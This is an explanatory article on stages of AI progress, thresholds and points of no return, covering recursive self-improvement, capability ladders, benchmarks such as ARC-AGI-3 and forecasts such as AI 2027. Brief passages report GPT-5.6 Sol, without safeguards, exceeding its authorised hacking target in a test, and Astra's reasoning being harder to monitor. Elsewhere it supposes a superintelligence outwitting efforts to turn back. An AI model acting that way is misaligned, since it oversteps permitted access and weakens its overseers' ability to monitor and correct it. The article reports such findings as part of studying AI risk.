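# Stages on the Way to Superintelligence, and Points of No Return

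## Background: stages, thresholds and points of no return

Researchers, forecasters and AI companies commonly divide progress in artificial intelligence (AI) into stages, from narrow AI through artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. They use these stages to describe how far the technology has come and to decide when it calls for new precautions. Some also believe there is a point of no return, after which people could no longer secure an outcome that had been open to them before. There is no agreement on whether such a point exists, where it would lie, or whether anyone could recognise it in time.

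### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A narrow AI is a system that performs well on one task or a small family of tasks. Examples are Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Despite their narrowness, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which presents a Google DeepMind scheme for grading AI systems, rates both programs as superhuman because no person can match either one at its task.

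AGI is a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. One such program could draft a contract, find the fault in a piece of software and learn an unfamiliar office job about as well as the people who now do such work. Researchers dispute whether any existing system qualifies. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two computer scientists, argued in 2023 that chatbots such as ChatGPT already were AGI because they could handle so many topics and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues classed the same chatbots as only "emerging" AGI, because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but fell short of a skilled adult at most other things.

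A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans, or organised groups of them, in nearly all cognitive work. It remains hypothetical. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, illustrates the idea with an imagined case in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The example limits the experts to 2010 technology because, with better tools, they might win by building a superintelligence of their own first.

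Definitions of AGI differ widely in the abilities they require. When Mark Gubrud first used the term, in a 1997 article on military technology, he meant systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Genewein and colleagues require only median human performance on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) repeats press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits, a test that depends as much on commercial success as on ability. Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Morris and colleagues require a general system to outperform every individual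 human, while Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large groups of experts. A machine that outperformed each living physicist, but not the physics profession as a whole, would meet only the first definition.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that AGI is a family of related concepts rather than a single well-defined threshold. They also point out that people confuse the dates of different stages. A capability may first exist inside the company that built it, then spread into widely used products, and only later affect productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

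### Stages, thresholds and lost options

A stage is a period of progress that may last for years. A threshold is a defined level of capability, or of speed of progress, at which people have reason to act differently. A point of no return is the time after which a given group of people can no longer secure an outcome they could have secured before. Writers often use AGI as the name of a stage, then treat its arrival as a threshold and that threshold as a point of no return, but each of these steps needs its own argument.

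Some thresholds are points that people choose on a scale. Morris and colleagues place "competent" AGI at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but they could have chosen the 60th, and a system at the 51st percentile hardly differs from one at the 49th. Other thresholds are points where progress itself starts to behave differently. These exist whether or not anyone defines them, like the freezing point of water.

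*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this sort. If AI systems do all the work of AI research, better systems supply more research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find. The "returns to research effort", *r*, measures the balance between these two effects. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. If *r* equals 1, the effects cancel and progress continues at the same rate. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Values of 0.9 and 1.1 are close together but lead to opposite outcomes, so 1 is a threshold in a stronger sense than a percentile is.

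A point of no return is always relative to some people and some outcome. Suppose that a few governments could cap the largest AI training runs today because only a handful of factories make the necessary chips. In ten years, with chips plentiful and widely distributed, they might no longer be able to, even though no AI system became more capable on the day they lost that option. Conversely, a company's system might cross a serious capability threshold while the company can still switch it off. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, therefore defines the point of no return by people's loss of influence over the risk, not by a level of machine ability. When the loss is broad and lasting, writers speak of lock-in, meaning that a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, has become very hard to change for a very long time.

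### Three questions

Progress might speed up abruptly at some level of ability, or the stages might change gradually from one to the next. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, leaned towards gradual change in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* He no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and doubted that two people would agree on the month or even the year of its arrival. Genewein and colleagues likewise suggest that progress may be better described as a series of large changes than as a single step.

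In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, says he thinks there might be mechanisms for reversing course even after AI systems begin to improve themselves. But people might refuse to use them, because cheap superintelligence would offer advances that are hard to give up. He adds that a superintelligent system could outwit anyone who tried to reverse course. A point of no return in the strict sense requires that people be unable to turn back, not just unwilling.

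People may see a change coming, notice it only as it happens, or recognize it only later. Seeing it coming requires a leading indicator, a measurement that moves before the change does. A lagging indicator moves only afterwards, as unemployment rises after a recession has begun. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. AI speeds up research while research problems get harder, and the gap between those two rates is hard to measure reliably in the early phase, when it would be most useful to know.

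Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a society could come to depend on AI so gradually that nobody noticed a sharp change, and still be unable to go back.

### Good and Vinge

The central argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good (1962) had already imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good was hopeful about the prospect, and opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building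 an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention that people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted by Vinge (1993) in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. For the outcome to be good, its makers would therefore have to secure its cooperation before it surpassed them. Good also thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

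In a 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The thirty years ended in 2023, but Vinge also gave a wider range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and traced the word to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. He expected early symptoms, such as the automation of higher and higher levels of work, but thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He did not believe that anyone could prevent the Singularity, because a country that banned the technology would only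 let others get it first, but he thought people could influence the conditions under which it began.

### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

The mechanism behind Good's explosion is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which improve theirs in turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, popularised the term. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that he distinguishes getting better at a task, such as chess, from the recursive kind of improvement, which increases the capacity to make further improvements. The process is "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is referring to this form when it describes a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", as quoted in the Harvard Gazette. Partial forms are more ordinary.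 Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already help to create better training data for the next generation.

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems act as extra research staff and help produce better AI systems, which then add to the research staff again. The loop runs fastest through software, because a developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, while new chips need factories and take years. Such loops are not new, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. In Chan and colleagues' account, AI may differ in how much of the work the product itself could take over. They also list frictions. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,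 Salvaggio (2026) argues that an improvement loop also needs some signal to replace human judgement of what counts as better, and that a signal that works for one task may not work for another.

Whether the loop counts as an explosion depends on its speed. Under exponential growth (d*x*/d*t* = *kx*), a quantity doubles at equal intervals, say once a year. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. With d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², for instance, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes twelve months, the next two take six and three. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds twenty-four months, so the curve goes to infinity at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Real systems do not reach infinity, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions typically bend such curves into an S shape long before then,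 though nobody knows where this would happen in AI research.

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. An intelligence explosion would make it short, compressing years of advances into months or less, but takeoff could also be slow. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways it could happen besides recursive improvement: further scaling of existing methods, new paradigms in AI, and very large collectives of AI systems. Self-improvement might also start before takeoff does. The glossary of AISafety.info, an introductory site, describes a "seed AI" as a system skilled enough at AI programming to begin improving itself recursively, possibly before it qualifies as AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the system's own work begins to drive most of its further improvement.

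### Benchmarks, time horizons and capability indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Researchers give the same problems to different models and compare the share that each one solves. The scores no longer distinguish the good models once they all score near the top, which Sarma and colleagues say often happens within two years of a leading benchmark's release. Scores are also misleading if the problems have leaked into the training data. Salvaggio points out that automatic marking favours problems with answers that a program can check, as in coding and mathematics, and that skill at those may not carry over to choosing a research question or recognising that an approach has failed.

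A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. The horizon is shorter if the required success rate is 80 per cent.

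A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A plain average doesn't work because different models have taken different tests, and some tests are easier than others. Benchmark stitching, which Genewein and colleagues consider a sound basis for extrapolation, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together from all the available scores. If models A and B share one test, and B and C share another, the method can place A and C on a common scale, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. The unit is a convention, so a single score means little. The slope of the best scores over time is more useful because it shows the speed of progress, and a change in slope suggests that the speed has changed. Neither an index nor a time horizon has a built-in threshold, so someone must still argue that a certain score or speed changes what people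 ought to do.

Writers on the subject fall into five broad groups. The first defines the stages by ability, and the second regards automated AI research as the decisive stage. The third warns that the point of no return can come before AI reaches any milestone. The fourth expects no agreed warning of the threshold, and the fifth denies that there is a single threshold.

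## The view that stages can be defined by ability

The simplest way to define a stage of AI progress is by what systems can do, usually compared with people. Several levels have an advantage over a single threshold called AGI, because people who disagree about AGI often have different levels in mind. Morris and colleagues place older definitions of AGI on a scale of such levels. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who called the chatbots of 2023 AGI, were describing the level that Morris and colleagues name "Emerging". The definition in OpenAI's charter fits "Exceptional" AGI, three levels higher. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could therefore agree with OpenAI on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

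Levels also make forecasts easier to check. A prediction that some system will match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks by 2028 is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "AGI soon". Levels also let a government or company decide what a developer must do at each one before anyone has a finished model to sell and a motive to argue against the rule. Morris and colleagues took as a precedent the standard levels of driving automation, which had already helped people discuss policy on self-driving cars. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) similarly tied containment and deployment measures to a series of AI Safety Levels.

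### Percentiles and autonomy

Morris and colleagues grade a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. They class its range as either narrow, meaning a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the table date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance bar | Narrow systems | General systems |
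|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculators, compilers | crowds of online workers, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
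| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a program's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system reaches a level when it meets the threshold on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some of them. The level depends only on the system's ability, not on how it works or whether anyone has released it.

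A separate scale describes how much of the work people hand over.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Ability likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | people do everything | none | those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI | loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI | excessive trust, targeted manipulation |
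| 3: Collaborator | person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI | emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, a person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI | mass loss of jobs |
| 5: Agent | AI works alone | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | misaligned goals, concentration of power |

Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. A company could build an Exceptional AGI and use it only as a consultant.

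The scheme has gaps that make it hard to apply. Morris and colleagues supply no benchmark, and they don't specify which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that the share is very high but below 100 per cent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace Morris and colleagues' two values for generality with a graded scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, this scale reflects the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

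Google DeepMind has since begun to fill the largest gap with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of the mental abilities that an AGI should match. It also proposes that testers give AI systems and people the same unpublished problems for each ability, then locate each system within the human range. However, the people would be a representative sample of adults rather than a sample of skilled adults. Most adults cannot program, so a system at the 50th percentile of all adults might be useless as a programmer. The new measurements therefore will not translate directly into the old levels.

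### Kinds of work, and a score out of 100

OpenAI defined its levels by kinds of work instead of percentiles. It showed them to its staff on 9 July 2024, according to PYMNTS, and Bloomberg reported them two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. A chatbot holds a conversation. In Quartz's fuller wording, a reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools, and an agent acts for its user over several days. An innovator helps with invention, and at the fifth level AI does the work of an entire organisation. In 2024, OpenAI placed itself at the first level and thought it was close to the second.

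The names are easy to remember and correspond to products a company might sell. But the reported definitions include no pass mark, and it isn't obvious where AGI falls on the scale, a question Goldman (2024) raised in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. A system that could do the work of a large research company would outperform any individual, which puts it past human-level AGI and towards superintelligence.

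*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most exact measure of the four. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it borrows its tests from psychology. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on mental tests, divides human intelligence into broad abilities. The paper uses ten: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

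GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. Most of the gain came from reasoning (0 to 7 points), mathematics (4 to 10) and hearing (0 to 6). Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, because neither could reliably retain new information from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills and specialised professional know-how out of the score, so a system could score 100 and still lack the skills for a particular job.

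### The range above AGI

These ladders have little to offer above human level, where a percentile has nothing left to count. Genewein and colleagues approach the problem from the top. They start from a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, V is the agent's expected reward on the task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. The sum runs over all tasks. Each extra bit of program length halves a task's weight, so simple tasks carry most of the weight. The score is useful only as a concept, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program and so nobody can compute the score exactly. It has a maximum, which an idealised agent called AIXI reaches, and in theory approximations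 to AIXI keep improving as they receive more computing power. The scale therefore runs continuously from the median person to that maximum, with no natural break at human level.

For this reason, Genewein and colleagues do not try to draw their two lines precisely. Their AGI corresponds to Competent AGI in the table above. Their superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of experts, lies beyond the table's top level. A system that performed at expert level in every area would fall between the two, and they do not name that stage. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once human help no longer improved its results, but they preferred the comparison with groups of experts, partly because the other test might be much harder to meet.

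Their four routes from AGI to superintelligence could all operate at once and strengthen one another. The first is scale. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Together these multiply "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year, though it is uncertain how much each increase improves ability. The second is new paradigms, which are nearly unpredictable. The third is large numbers of AGI agents dividing up work like a company's staff, so that the group becomes superhuman although no member is. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, where forecasters have no historical record on which to base a model.

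The third route is a problem for any ladder of ability. Even if ten million copies of a Competent AGI outperform every research institute in the world, each copy is still at Level 2. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. But graders must then decide what counts as the system, and a similar decision matters for models that already exist.

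### Where GPT-6 Astra stands

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 96 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert scientific knowledge. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, down from the previous best bound of 240. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a benchmark of professional work, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

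These results put Astra surprisingly high on OpenAI's own five-level scale, and it seems to have reached the fourth level more clearly than the third. It answers science questions at the level of a reasoner, and the theorem about primes is the sort of thing that an innovator, the fourth level, should help with. An agent, the third level, should work for days at a time, but Astra's OSWorld tasks took about forty minutes each.

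The Google DeepMind ladder places Astra lower and less precisely, at the first or second of five levels, because it is at least Emerging and plausibly Competent. Parts of its mathematics look Exceptional or better, but a general rating depends on how it compares with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's tables compare it with other models. Its score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, for example, might be above or below a competent office worker's. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

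Someone would have to go through the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues by hand to place Astra on their scale. The result would depend heavily on how the examiner scored memory. In Codex, OpenAI's programming product, Astra can keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search its earlier sessions. If the examiner counts the notes as long-term memory, Astra could earn points where GPT-5 earned none. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) regards such external aids as a way to fake persistence. An examiner who agreed would give Astra zero for long-term memory, which would cap its total score at 90.

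### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that built it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and measures efficiency by counting moves. It tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them.

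*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on the day of Astra's launch, reports two sets of results. They come from different harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it can use and remember. The Standard harness treats all models alike and lets each decide which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard run cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness.

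Before Astra came out, OpenAI had argued for the richer setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compact its history. OpenAI says that these settings better match real-world performance and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. For Astra, OpenAI reported only the higher figure and wrote that the model "saturates" the benchmark. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI also declared the AGI era based on that score.

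ARC Prize drew a different conclusion. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and the foundation called the model a step change. But it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra did not solve them there. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it had also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life. The two organisations therefore disagreed about which score to lead with and what a perfect score would mean.

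Which score to use depends on the purpose. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing developers. The Next Web points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent came from that harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent, not the 99.9 per cent used in much of the publicity. The gain is still very large. The higher score is more relevant to what customers could do with Astra, since any developer can call the features behind it. Harnesses can also raise the scores of other developers' models. One built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. If a law imposed new duties on any model that scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 but didn't name the harness, OpenAI and its regulator could both cite a genuine result and disagree about whether the duties applied.

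Astra made a large advance on one measure but none on a broader one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, gave it 61 on the general index in use at launch, the same score as its predecessor. The firm replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day.

### Uneven abilities

Critics of ladders object that no single rung can fit a system, such as Astra, whose abilities differ so much. Averaging the scores does not solve this, because very different systems can get the same average. Under equal weights, a system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory scores 90 per cent, the same as a capable all-rounder that scores 90 per cent in all ten, even though the system without memory could learn nothing new from one day to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) traces the problem to the arithmetic mean, which lets exceptional strength in one ability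 hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give the system without memory zero. Reynolds likewise doubts that a system that cannot retain information deserves to be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere.

Morris and colleagues expected ability to be uneven across tasks. Each of their levels sets a minimum for most tasks, and they want developers to publish the mix of levels that each model reaches. Hendrycks and colleagues print all ten scores beside the total and explain that they weighted them equally to reward breadth. Genewein and colleagues concede that real systems may have jagged profiles, but they consider rough definitions adequate for their purpose because they define superintelligence as so far above AGI that the exact threshold for either matters little.

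Despite the objection, the ladder can still describe systems if it is turned into a profile of abilities. It is less useful for deciding when to act, because a profile of ten abilities gives no single date on which a duty begins. One remedy is to attach duties to particular abilities. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra against cyberattacks because the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that decision did not depend on whether Astra was an AGI.

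### Danger and reversibility

A percentile ranks a system among people but does not show what harm it could do. Two systems might both be at the 90th percentile on most tasks, while one is especially good at translation and the other at designing pathogens. Conduct can also vary independently of ability. In an OpenAI test built around a difficult or impossible hacking task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. A ranking by ability would not show either of these differences.

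Morris and colleagues accept part of this. They warn that a system might become good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. They lean towards including dangerous abilities in an AGI benchmark, though a public test could help malicious people train systems to have them. They also think that most harm from systems below Expert AGI will probably come from human misuse or accidents. They expect Expert AGI to make fewer mistakes but say it could displace many workers, and they expect the most extreme risks to arise mainly with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. These judgements are plausible, but they do not follow from the percentiles. Hendrycks and colleagues claim less for their score, which they say does not directly predict automation or economic effects.

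Their best answer is the separate scale of autonomy. If people can keep a very capable system in a modest role, reaching a level of ability is not in itself a point of no return. But the autonomy scale measures how much control people have handed over, not whether they could take it back. Two hospitals, for example, might let the same AI system run their wards without supervision. One keeps its trained staff in reserve, while the other has dismissed them. Both are at the fifth level of autonomy, but only the first could switch the system off tomorrow without closing its wards.

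Progress through the levels may also be uneven, even though they look evenly spaced. Morris and colleagues themselves note that a system that can learn new skills may reach the next level sooner. Other writers go further and say that one skill, AI research, determines how fast all the others improve.

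## The view that automated AI research is the decisive stage

On this view, the most important question is whether AI can do AI research, however many other tasks it has mastered. Automating legal work changes the practice of law, but automating AI research changes how quickly AI improves at law, medicine and everything else. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Such researchers commonly believe that AI will change the world more than all previous technological revolutions did, and the paper traces that belief to this idea.

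The view holds only if automated research speeds up progress by a large factor and the gains carry over from AI research to other kinds of work.

### Bostrom's ratio and the crossover

Nick Bostrom expressed the first claim as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces only a small gain. The effort comes from the project's staff, outsiders such as chipmakers and academic researchers, and the system itself. The system contributes nothing until it can do research, and its share of the effort then grows as it improves.

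A system can pass Bostrom's crossover, the point at which it contributes more effort than everyone else combined, without setting off an explosion. Suppose that people supply 100 units of effort and the system supplies 25, and that the system's contribution doubles with each new version. The crossover comes just after the system's contribution reaches 100 units. After three new versions, the system supplies 200 units, and the total has risen from 125 to 300. If recalcitrance has stayed the same, progress is now 2.4 times as fast as it was at the start. If recalcitrance has also risen by a factor of 2.4, the pace has not changed, even though the system now supplies two-thirds of the effort.

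Bostrom also worked through some simple cases. If effort and recalcitrance are both constant, ability rises linearly. Once the system supplies most of the effort, effort grows with ability, so ability grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant and hyperbolically if recalcitrance falls as ability rises. He thought recalcitrance might be low near human level, since a single missing insight could be holding back an otherwise almost complete system. He concluded that a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive.

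Yudkowsky treated the problem as one of returns on investment, asking how much more ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Nobody knows how to measure the quantities in either version; recalcitrance, for example, has no unit. Later forecasters replaced these terms with things they could at least hope to count.

### From 20 to 100 per cent of tasks

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed measuring takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. Takeoff begins when AI can readily automate 20 per cent of these tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it can readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably automate a task within about a year, so the measure doesn't depend on how quickly employers actually adopt AI. Davidson's median estimate for the length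 of takeoff was about three years, and he gave roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than a year.

In his model, the length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20 per cent automation, and on how quickly developers can add it. They add it faster as AI does more of the research, because they find better algorithms sooner.

The last few per cent of automation might matter most, because the tasks left to people limit the speed of the whole project. Suppose a research project consists of tasks done one after another, and AI does its share instantly. With 80 per cent of the work automated, people must still do the remaining fifth, so the project can go at most 5 times as fast. The limit is 20 times at 95 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent, and only full automation removes it. The limit is less strict in Davidson's model, because a developer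 can move staff and computing power to the tasks AI cannot yet do, but the speed-up follows the same general pattern.

A measure of all cognitive work can miss the stage that this view considers decisive, because AI might be able to do all of AI research while it can still do only half of other office work. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) looks more directly at how AI contributes to its own development, through three feedback loops in which AI improves software, designs better chips, and produces more chips. The software loop is the fastest and could drive the first acceleration on its own.

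### The milestones of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events through to the end. In the scenario, AI first automates coding and then the rest of AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

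The group later built a forecasting model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and revised the milestones. The table combines the newer definitions with the speed-ups the group had assumed for *AI 2027*. The last column shows how long a year of progress at the normal pace would take with each speed-up.

| Milestone | Definition | Assumed speed-up | Time for a year's progress |
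|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 5 times | 2.4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 25 times | about 15 days |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | beats the company's best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats the median one | 250 times | about 35 hours |
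| Top-expert-dominating AI | can automate all white-collar work | none (a later addition) | – |
| Superintelligence | much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2,000 times | about 4 hours |

At 5 times the old pace, a year's progress takes 2.4 months (12 ÷ 5), and at 25 times it takes 14.6 days (365 ÷ 25). A developer that kept up the 25-fold pace for only two months would make about four years' progress. However, these speed-ups apply to algorithms and not to the supply of computing power, and the group attributed only about half of recent AI progress to algorithms. If the other half continues at its old pace, a 5-fold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress 3 times as fast (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1), so a year's progress takes four months. A 25-fold speed-up makes overall progress 13 times as fast, so a year's progress takes four weeks. That is still very fast,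 but it would give a government about twice as long to react as it would have if all progress sped up 25-fold.

The group's first milestone was originally a "superhuman coder". To reach it, a company had to be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the choice in the table instead. This avoids having to list tasks or pick a percentile, but no company faces the choice, so outsiders have no event to watch for. People could also still be useful after the test for a superhuman AI researcher is met, because a company could prefer AI researchers alone to people alone and still do better with both.

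Coding comes first in the sequence because it is easier to check than research. An automated coder could write a thousand experiments overnight, but no developer has enough computing power to run them all at full scale, so someone has to choose which ones to run. Forecasters call the ability to choose well research taste. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people consider it the main limit on progress and the main reason developers still need human researchers. The AI Futures Model therefore treats the automation of research taste as a separate stage between the automation of coding and an intelligence explosion.

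The group's newest forecasts are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November 2026. The forecasters all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if developers do not deliberately slow down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

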